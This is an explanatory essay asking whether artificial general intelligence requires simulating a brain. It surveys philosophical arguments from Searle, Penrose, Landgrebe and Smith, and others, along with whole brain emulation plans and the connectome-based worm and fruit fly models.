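# Does artificial general intelligence require simulating a brain?

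## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and researchers have long disagreed about how closely a machine would have to imitate it. Some hold that AGI would require a working copy of a brain. Others see the brain as one of many possible solutions and look for a different one that suits computers.

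In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) asked whether AI is about simulating human intelligence and answered, "Sometimes but not always or even usually." He divided research into two lines. Because humans are intelligent, researchers on the "biological" line try to imitate human psychology or physiology. Those on the "phenomenal" line study common-sense facts about the world and the problems anyone must solve to achieve a goal. To write a program that plans a journey, for example, they would work out what any planner must know about trains, tickets and time, without needing to study how a traveller's brain does it. McCarthy saw the two lines as a race and expected both to succeed eventually, though progress on both seemed slow to him.

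Imitating psychology is very different from imitating physiology, though McCarthy listed them together. A program can follow the steps a person reports while solving a puzzle without containing anything like a nerve cell, and a model of nerve cells can run without its builders knowing what steps of thought it goes through.

### Four claims about copying the brain

People who link AGI to brain simulation may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

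The strongest claim is that a copy of the brain is necessary for a machine to be generally intelligent. The title question asks about this claim, and a single working AGI of another design would refute it.

The claim that simulating a brain is sufficient for general intelligence is separate from the claim that it is necessary. Sufficiency means that a faithful enough model of a brain would be generally intelligent. Someone can accept this and still think that a system built another way could be generally intelligent too. In their 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that someone could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence. Copying it would require a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment, along with enough theory to know which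 facts to collect.

Others claim only that copying the brain is the quickest route to artificial general intelligence, which is an engineering judgement that can go out of date. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that brain emulation had a well-defined goal and looked reachable by extending existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. A reader might have found this persuasive and still believed that many other designs would eventually work.

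The weakest claim is that the brain is a useful source of ideas, which hardly anyone denies. McCarthy himself granted that researchers can learn how to make machines solve problems by watching other people or by observing their own methods. When a program that borrows something from the brain does well, its success supports this claim, but not the claim that general intelligence requires simulating a brain.

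### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals with brief electrical pulses. Neurons influence one another at junctions called synapses, mostly by releasing chemicals across a tiny gap, and the strength of a synapse sets how much one cell's activity affects the next. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses for one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers preserve the brain of a dead animal, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. By September 2025, complete connectomes existed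 only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. Even a perfect connectome is only a wiring diagram. The images contain little information about which chemicals a synapse uses or how easily a cell fires, and a modeller needs both to work out what the circuit does.

### Three levels of description

Saying that a machine copies a brain leaves open which aspects of the brain it copies. The neuroscientist David Marr offered a way to specify this in his book *Vision* (1982). He argued that completely understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The top level is what the device computes and why. The middle level is the algorithm, a definite procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and how the device represents those inputs and outputs. The bottom level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

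Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It computes addition, which is the right thing to compute because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles should change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition, however the machine works inside. The usual algorithm writes the prices in Arabic numerals and adds them column by column from the right, carrying a digit when a column passes nine. The register's physical parts are wires and transistors, but a child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm without them. A shopkeeper with an abacus gets the same total but represents the numbers as positions of beads and follows rules for moving them, so both the algorithm and the hardware are different.

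The three levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr noted that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wiring is easy to add and grows in three dimensions. The computers of his day had roughly as many connections as switching elements, so they suited serial algorithms, which do one thing after another, while brains suit parallel algorithms, which do many things at once. He did not think this difference prevented computers from having the brain's abilities, since a programmer can rewrite any parallel algorithm as a serial one.

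Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Both were based on the same theory of what stereo vision has to compute. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the algorithm they published in 1979, not the one they published in 1976. Marr added that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they rely on. Two systems could therefore behave alike on ordinary tasks but differently on hard or strange ones.

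### What a universal computer can run

The idea that a computer could run a model of a brain goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* describes a Turing machine as an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of rules. Turing showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning they can read the table of any other Turing machine and do what that machine would do. Modern computers work on this principle, and a program is in effect the table of the machine the computer imitates.

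*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the example of a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. Two tables describe this machine completely. One gives the next position for each current position and lever setting, and the other gives the state of the lamp for each position. A computer that stores these tables can work out everything the machine will do. The same holds for any machine that moves between definite states, provided the computer has enough storage and speed.

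Philosophers disagree about whether the Church–Turing thesis shows that a computer can simulate a real brain. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, thought it did, and that a computer could obviously simulate the brain just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, objects that the thesis covers only what a person could work out by rote with pencil and paper. A Turing machine can exactly simulate any organ that computable functions fully describe, but it is an open question whether a completed neuroscience will need noncomputable functions. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a stronger, "physical" version of the thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system computes. They conceded that even if this is true, it does not show that anyone could build a computer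 big and fast enough. Copeland is right that the original thesis leaves open whether the brain can be fully described by computable functions, but nobody has shown that it can't be.

If a computer can run a model of a brain, it can also run a payroll, a chess program and procedures that no one has yet thought of. Turing noted that someone must program the computer afresh for each new machine it is to mimic, and the mathematics does not identify which program would produce intelligence. McCarthy admitted that researchers could not yet say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. Universality is therefore no more a reason to copy a brain in software than to write something quite different. It also does not establish that the mind works by computation. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, argues that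 the Church–Turing thesis does not support that view, which must be judged as an empirical hypothesis.

Computers and nervous systems both use electricity, but that doesn't prove that they work alike either. Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer planned in the nineteenth century, was to be entirely mechanical. He thought anyone looking for similarities between the two should look for "mathematical analogies of function."

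### Simulation, emulation and multiple realizability

In everyday speech, a simulation is any computer model, but brain researchers use the word more narrowly. Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, define a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what causes them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. Most people who ask whether AGI requires simulating a brain mean emulating one.

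Sandberg and Bostrom also put the difference in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t and I(t) its input. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state, X(t), and rules, F and G. The model is a simulation if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within a set tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. The brain is probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until two runs no longer agree, so no model could meet this standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a looser standard, under which a model is good enough if its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

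Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. This failure to reproduce a particular person leaves open how intelligent the model is, since a machine could be a poor copy of any person and still be good at mathematics.

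The phrase "at some chosen level of detail" matters because an emulation leaves some details out. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and the operations of its processor, but ignores the voltages in its circuits. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain could be ignored in the same way. It might be enough to model whole neurons and their synapses, or a modeller might have to include hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or single molecules.

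Multiple realizability is the philosophical thesis that physically different mechanisms can produce the same mental state or ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, as an argument against philosophers who identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were a particular brain state, all these animals would have to share a physical and chemical condition that occurs when, and only when, they are in pain. Putnam thought this very unlikely. Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974. If pain has a different physical basis in humans and octopuses, a law linking pain to its physical basis must list many alternatives, and that list would not count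 as a single kind of thing in any physical science. Fodor concluded that psychology does not reduce to physics, even though every particular mental event is physical.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* recounts that early defenders of the thesis used an analogy with software. A command such as "copy" runs on many kinds of hardware, and no one physical process is common to them all. In 1988 Putnam distinguished two ways in which mental states might be plastic. They might be "compositionally" plastic, meaning that different materials can realise the same state, and they might also be "computationally" plastic, meaning that systems in different computational states can share a mental state. Brain emulation needs only compositional plasticity, because it keeps the brain's organisation and changes the material. Anyone who expects AGI from an algorithm unlike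 the brain's must assume something like computational plasticity, and the portability of software is no evidence for that.

Either idea is easier to defend if one describes abilities loosely. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complained in 1999 that philosophers sort mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which almost guarantees that they will find the same mental state in many mechanisms. For example, "plays chess and makes the mistakes that people make" is a much finer description of an ability than "plays chess". Anyone who claims that two mechanisms have the same ability needs to state how finely they are describing it.

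### Ability and consciousness

McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." This definition concerns what a system can do, not whether it is conscious, that is, whether it has experiences that feel like something. Turing also kept intelligence separate from consciousness. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this a strong objection, but saw no need to worry about it if a machine could pass anyway. McCarthy remarked that a machine could fail the test and still be intelligent, because it might know too little about people to pass for one.

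Searle's position shows why it helps to separate ability from consciousness. He accepted that a computer can simulate the brain's operations but denied that running a program is enough for having a mind, because a program manipulates symbols by their form, and form doesn't guarantee meaning. If he is right, a machine might prove theorems, run a company and learn any trade without understanding any of it, and it would still be an AGI as defined above. McCarthy counted Searle among those who find the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent, and at least part of their disagreement was about what "intelligent" means. People can measure ability by setting tasks, but they have no agreed test for consciousness. Consciousness bears on whether AGI requires simulating a brain only if some ability depends on it.

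### How much of the brain to copy

The main positions differ in how much of the brain a machine would copy. At one end, some people hold that AGI requires a living brain or a copy faithful to whatever physical processes give the brain its powers. Advocates of whole brain emulation would reproduce the neurons and their connections in software, and many of them regard this as one of several ways to AGI. Some researchers copy only the brain's principles of learning, in networks whose units resemble neurons loosely at best. Researchers in cognitive simulation leave out neurons and try to write programs that go through the same steps of thought as a person solving a problem. McCarthy favoured the view at the other end, that any mechanism that solves the problem will do. People who hold this view often also believe that computers have long been fast enough and that the main thing missing is the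 right algorithm.

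## The view that only a brain or a faithful copy of one will do

People who think AGI requires a brain, or a faithful copy of one, can argue that the brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, and that neuroscientists cannot yet say which of its features produce intelligence and which merely keep it alive. An engineer who leaves some features out therefore risks omitting one that intelligence needs.

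Biology gives some reason to take this view seriously. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives examples in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), a paper on whether AI could be conscious. Neurons signal with nitric oxide, which diffuses freely through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao has pointed out that silicon replacements for neurons would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places. Some of a neuron's electrical pulses also seem to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so a modeller cannot cleanly separate the cell's signalling from its metabolism.

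Evolved designs can depend on such details even in electronics. Adrian Thompson used genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary a set of designs and keep the best, to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to fix by evolving them in fridges set at different temperatures.

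Anyone copying one of those circuits would have been wise to copy everything, including the power supply. But someone who only wanted a chip that did the same job could have designed one in the usual way, and it would have worked in any room. Similarly, not knowing which features of the brain matter gives people who copy brains a good reason to leave out as little as they can, but it isn't evidence that an AGI of another design would need all of those features.

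The same biology is also a reason to doubt that software could faithfully copy a brain. A program normally gives the same result on any computer, and the hardware has to use energy correcting errors to guarantee this. Seth contrasts this with "mortal" computation, an idea from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others, which can't be separated from the particular hardware that carries it out. Because brains use so little energy, Seth thinks any computing they do is likely to be mortal. If so, software could only approximate what a brain does, and nobody knows how close the approximation would have to be.

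### Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), hold that AGI would require an emulation of the human brain and that nobody will ever make one. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and the rest of the central nervous system) in software.
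3. Emulating a system's behaviour in software requires a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
4. Such models are impossible for complex systems.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore nobody can emulate it, and AGI is impossible.

For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system's behaviour depends on more of its past than the last step or two, and describing the system by averages over space and time loses information. Its boundaries can shift, and its elements can come and go. Simon (2023), in a review of their book, treats the whole argument as depending on a list of seven such features. Turbulence in a fluid is among the simplest examples, yet Landgrebe and Smith maintain that nobody can model even this in a way that lets a computer work out the flow. They think approximate models fail too, because the results drift away from reality exponentially.

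Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Some things are impossible only with today's technology, such as controlled nuclear fusion that gives out more energy than it takes in, which was their example when they wrote. Others would break the laws of physics. When they call AGI impossible, they mostly mean a third kind, mathematical impossibility. Their model is the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program and input whether the program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. They liken AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and they also hold that no one will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow.

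In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most a practical obstacle. He points out that mathematicians prove the halting problem unsolvable by assuming that an algorithm solves it and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the assumption that someone has modelled a complex system. They report that known mathematics cannot model one, and they grant that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But they dismiss the possibility of a big enough discovery because leading figures, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, had ruled it out, which Rapaport calls an appeal to authority. He adds that the textbook they rely on most, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, describes complex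 systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

Rapaport also questions whether the model would have to be so exact. People drive cars and hold conversations with partial and often mistaken ideas of their surroundings. An AGI would only have to fall somewhere within the range of human abilities, without matching any particular person's brain. He compares premise 2 to the claim that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder. Proving that every ladder is too short would not show that a rocket couldn't get there.

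Landgrebe and Smith say they consider and reject alternatives to emulation. But premise 2 also gets some of its plausibility from how they use the word "emulation". They define it as the imitation of one thing's behaviour by another, which leaves out inner workings. In that loose sense, any AGI might count as an emulation of people, since it would have to do what they can do. Premise 3 is then false, because a machine can be as good as a person at chess or law without predicting what any person would do. If emulation is instead defined strictly, as reproducing the brain's internal causes and effects, premise 3 is easier to believe, but premise 2 is then the claim in dispute.

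One of their more specific claims has already failed. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation. *In Our Own Image* (2024), an article on their book, notes that the book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Rapaport granted that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he denied that it understands what it writes.

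Even if the whole argument worked, it would not support trying to reach AGI by emulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith apply their mathematics to neural networks and all other possible AI software, and brain emulation is the case they reject most directly. Using their argument to support emulation would mean keeping premise 2, the least supported step, and rejecting premise 4, to which they devote much of the book.

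### Searle's Chinese room

Landgrebe and Smith deny that a machine could ever perform as people do, but Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, was willing to suppose that it could. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never mentions whether he did. Schank's program could do the same using stored information about restaurants.

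Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running those rules as a program would do, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to produce understanding.

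Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Another reply, from Berkeley and MIT, is the important one for brain emulation. Its proponents imagine a program that simulates the sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a Chinese speaker who is reading the stories. They argue that the machine must surely understand the stories if the speaker does. Searle found this an odd proposal from believers in AI, since he had thought the whole idea was to explain the mind without having to know how the brain works. He then changed the thought experiment so that the man in the room operates a set of water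 pipes, with a connection for every synapse in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's causal powers, its ability to produce states that are about something.

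So Searle's argument counts against a perfect emulation of a brain on an ordinary computer as much as it does against Schank's restaurant program. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued instead, in *Could a Machine Think?*, that classical AI was unlikely to yield conscious machines but that systems which mimic the brain might. Searle's water-pipe example is meant to rule out this possibility too, at least for systems that mimic the brain by running a program.

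Searle accepted that a machine could think. He said that people are such machines, and that an artificial nervous system with neurons, axons and dendrites sufficiently like ours could obviously think too. He required a thinking machine to have the brain's causal powers, but left open whether something with a different chemistry could have them. He called this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. McCarthy therefore overstated the disagreement when he wrote that Searle found the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent.

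The argument also has little bearing on ability. The thought experiment stipulates that the man in the room gives flawless answers. Searle wrote that a system could duplicate the input and output capabilities of a native speaker and still not understand Chinese, and that his adding machine can calculate without understanding anything. To turn the Chinese room into an argument against AGI, someone would have to show that some task can't be done without understanding. Searle assumes in his example that conversation, a very broad task, can be done without it.

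### Penrose's argument that insight is not computable

The mathematician Roger Penrose does make a claim about performance. Writing about his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) argues that conscious thinking is not algorithmic, and that a computer could not properly simulate even its outward effects. He describes Searle's position as tenable but not very helpful, because Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a brain but then cannot explain why the brain has a mind and the computer has none.

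The argument rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. He showed how to construct, for any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic with rules that a machine could apply, a sentence about numbers that is true but that the axioms cannot prove. A mathematician who trusts the axioms can see that the sentence is true, and so seems able to do something that the machine cannot. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas used Gödel's work in 1961 to argue that no computer can simulate human intelligence, according to *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose* (1995), a review of Penrose's second book on the subject.

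Penrose argues that if thinking is not computable, then some physical laws must not be computable either, because minds depend on brains and brains obey physical laws. He looks for these laws in the unexplained border between the quantum world of atoms and the everyday world of cricket balls, and expects a future theory of that border to be noncomputational. He concedes that most physicists see no need for a new theory there. He also suggests where in the brain such physics might act, but says his arguments don't depend critically on this.

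McCarthy answered the mathematical part in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of the second book. He pointed out that a program can also carry out Gödel's construction and apply it to its own axioms to get a stronger system. Penrose's side can reply that the stronger system has an unprovable sentence of its own, and the argument then continues through ever larger infinite numbers and into technical questions of logic. McCarthy found it implausible that the powers of human thought, outside one branch of mathematics, depend on how those questions are settled.

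McCarthy thought that Penrose seemed stronger than a machine partly because Penrose used two kinds of reasoning that he implicitly denied to programs. The first was reasoning about theories in general, treating them as objects, and McCarthy saw no reason why a program could not do that. The second was what logicians call nonmonotonic reasoning, in which people reach conclusions they might later have to withdraw, as they do when they prefer the simplest explanation of something. McCarthy said that mathematicians came to accept the axiom of choice, a basic principle of set theory, by informal nonmonotonic reasoning, which researchers had begun to formalise for computers.

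McCarthy gave an example of how a program can work within the limits of Gödel's theorem. A robot may need to work out that it does not know someone's telephone number and cannot deduce it. To conclude that something does not follow from its beliefs, it must assume those beliefs are consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction. Gödel showed that it cannot prove their consistency from the beliefs alone. But it can conclude that if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them, and that is enough reason to look the number up. Similarly, mathematicians can see that Gödel's sentence is true if the axioms are consistent, but a machine can prove that too. To do better than the machine, they would need some way of being certain that the axioms are consistent, and Penrose would have to show both that this certainty is justified and that no program could have it.

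McCarthy gave a shorter answer in his 2007 introduction to AI. No algorithm can decide for every equation of a certain type whether it has a solution in whole numbers, but McCarthy noted that people cannot guarantee to solve every such equation either. Penrose's supporters take the fact that people regularly solve these equations as a sign of something beyond computation. But an AI only needs algorithms as capable as people, and the theorems do not rule those out.

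If Penrose were right, emulating a brain on an ordinary computer would fail however detailed the scan, as would every other program. The emulation would follow computable rules where the brain does not, so sooner or later it would behave differently. His argument does not make a biological brain necessary, though. He thought that a properly intelligent device would have to be conscious and use the same noncomputable physics, but he did not say that it must be made of neurons. He added that nobody yet knew enough physics to build one, even in principle. Penrose makes a claim about outward behaviour, so a program's achievements can count against him in a way that they cannot count against Searle. He guessed in 1990 that no algorithmic computer would properly pass Turing's test, at least in the foreseeable future.

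### Building the physics instead of computing it

Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist, wants to build brain tissue rather than model it. In *The modern phlogiston*, published in The Conversation, he complains that everyone working on AGI uses computers, and that they confuse a model of a thing with the thing itself. A computed model of fire does not set the computer alight, and a trainee pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator is still in Melbourne, however good the simulator is. Hales proposes to make inorganic brain tissue that uses what he calls the actual physics of cognition, meaning both the pulses that travel along neurons and the electromagnetic fields through which neurons also influence one another. He would use the chip industry's materials in a different arrangement and put the tissue in a body of some kind. He doesn't think he needs a theory of cognition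 first, since people cooked with fire long before they could explain combustion.

Of these arguments, this one comes closest to saying that general intelligence, as an ability, needs what the brain has. But it depends on intelligence being like fire or flight, and simulations of some other things do the real job. A contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really does add and multiply. Much of what people call intelligence is similar. A proof produced by a simulated mathematician, for example, would still be a proof. Hales would be right about ability if the brain's electromagnetic fields did something useful that a computer could not calculate well enough, but his analogies don't show that they do. He supports them with the failure of computer-based AGI since the 1950s, but that evidence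 would no longer hold if a computer-based attempt succeeded.

His history of flight could equally support engineers who ignore the brain. The Wright brothers took inspiration from birds, then tested shapes in a wind tunnel and built an aircraft without feathers. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin making the same point: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

Seth makes much more cautious claims about ability than Hales, though he too thinks it may be impossible to separate what brains do from what they are made of. He defends biological naturalism, a term he takes from Searle, by which he means that only living systems, and perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He says his positive arguments apply to consciousness, not to the brain's cognitive functions in general. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, and accepts that a sufficiently accurate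 simulation of intelligence may count as real intelligence. Computers, for example, play chess even if they have no humanlike understanding of the game. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's paper, Johannes Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, which would weaken the link to biology even for consciousness.

Seth leaves open the possibility that some forms of intelligence might depend on the organisation of living matter in ways that no silicon system could reproduce closely enough. He connects this idea with the biologist Michael Levin, but does not name an intellectual task that would require such intelligence. If there were one, a brain emulation running on ordinary chips would presumably fail at it too.

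## Copying a whole brain in a computer: the case for it and the results so far

People who want to emulate a brain in software disagree with Hales about what a computer can reproduce, but like him, they hope engineers can build an intelligent system without first having a theory of intelligence. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a detailed plan for doing so. If a model got the brain's parts and their local interactions right, intelligence would follow. For example, if the brain links the features of an object by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm, an accurate model of the neurons and synapses would produce the same rhythm, even if its programmers had never heard of this mechanism.

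Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible emulations by how much of the original they preserve. A "species generic" emulation of a human brain would show the full range of human behaviour and the full human capacity to learn. An "individual" emulation would also keep most of one person's memories and skills. Much of the popular interest in the subject is in uploading, the hope of living on as software, which would require an individual emulation. AGI would not require one, since an emulation that had lost its donor's memories might still be generally intelligent.

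### Scanning, translation and simulation

Engineers would begin by slicing and photographing a brain, as researchers do to make a connectome. The images would have to be sharp enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which can be 50 nanometres across or less. Most participants at a 2007 workshop held in Oxford by Sandberg and Bostrom's institute thought this would take a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

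Next, software would turn the images into a model. It would correct distortions, trace each cell, find its synapses and identify its type. It would then estimate the properties that determine how the cell behaves, such as how much input makes it fire, and store them in a database with an entry for every part.

Finally, a computer would run the model by updating the state of every part from moment to moment. It would also have to simulate a body and probably some surroundings, so that the brain could perceive and act.

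The plan assumes that engineers can ignore what happens below some level of detail, just as an emulator of an old computer ignores the voltages in its circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids have no such cut-off, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale too. Landgrebe and Smith also used turbulence as an example of something that can't be modelled. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no cut-off either. Most of the workshop's participants expected the brain's cut-off to lie somewhere between whole neurons that fire pulses and the chemical concentrations inside parts of a neuron. Two of them thought that early emulations might have to include detail down to protein complexes.

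### A model neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest models at the upper end of that range. It ignores the cell's shape and keeps track of one number, V, the voltage across the cell's membrane. Between pulses, or "spikes", the voltage follows the equation

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R · I

V_rest is the voltage of an undisturbed cell, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's electrical resistance. The time constant τ sets how slowly the voltage responds. The leak term, −(V − V_rest), pulls the voltage back towards rest, and R · I is the effect of the incoming current. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron spikes, passes a signal to the neurons it connects to, and returns to its resting voltage.

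Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50, τ is 20 milliseconds and R · I is 30 millivolts. This steady input would eventually hold the voltage 30 millivolts above rest if the neuron never fired. In the first millisecond the voltage rises by about 30/20, or 1.5 millivolts, to −68.5. The leak now offsets part of the input, so in the next millisecond the voltage rises by (30 − 1.5)/20, or about 1.4 millivolts. It reaches the threshold after 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds, so the neuron fires about 45 times a second. Doubling the input raises the rate to about 123 times a second, while halving it makes the voltage level off at −55, below the threshold, so the neuron never fires.

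In a model of a whole brain, each neuron's input comes from the spikes of the neurons that connect to it. A modeller with a connectome, a map of the brain's connections, can use the number of synapses from one neuron to another as the strength of that connection, making it positive if the first neuron excites the second and negative if it inhibits it. The equation for each neuron contains nothing about food or danger, so if the model responds sensibly to sugar, that must be mostly because of the wiring.

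### The worm

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. John White and colleagues took 15 years to make it. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. They combined sections from five animals and found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where two cells are in direct electrical contact.

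Forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but signals pass only from its neurons to its body. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also feeds information about the worm's surroundings back to its neurons. It models 136 of the neurons, dividing each into many small compartments with up to 14 types of ion channel, and gives the worm a soft body with 96 muscles. The model zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its builders checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from five real ones and extended the results to similar cells. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms.

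They had to do this because the wiring diagram is a poor guide to how the worm's neurons affect one another. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring diagram predicts, because neurons also release substances that reach cells they share no synapse with. The worm has over 300 neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act this way, and the existing simulations leave them out.

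There is still no emulation because modellers lack measurements of what each neuron does with its inputs. Computing power is not the obstacle, since an ordinary home computer can run a model of 302 neurons. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed to get the missing measurements by systematically disturbing every neuron and recording the effects, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

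### The fruit fly

The fruit fly provides the best evidence so far that a wiring diagram can tell modellers a lot about behaviour. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting it. In 2025 Berg and colleagues released a map of a male's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. About 33,000 of these are in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls much of the movement of its legs and wings.

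Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire data to build a model of more than 127,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, and used other researchers' predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to determine whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts, fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

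They then activated other sensory neurons in the model, such as those that taste water or bitter substances or detect movement of the antennae. They observed which neurons responded, and switched off some neurons to see which responses depended on them. To check the results, they recorded from real flies and used genetic tools and light to silence or activate the same neurons. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. The experiments supported, for example, its new prediction that a little-known group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, inhibits feeding. The results for grooming are especially persuasive because Shiu and colleagues had set the model's one free number using the feeding circuit.

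These predictions concern which neurons drive a few simple reactions, which are only a small part of a fly's behavior. In the model, every neuron is silent until the experimenter activates some of them, whereas a living brain is always active. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, note that nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons firing at their natural background rates. The model also has no gap junctions and cannot learn.

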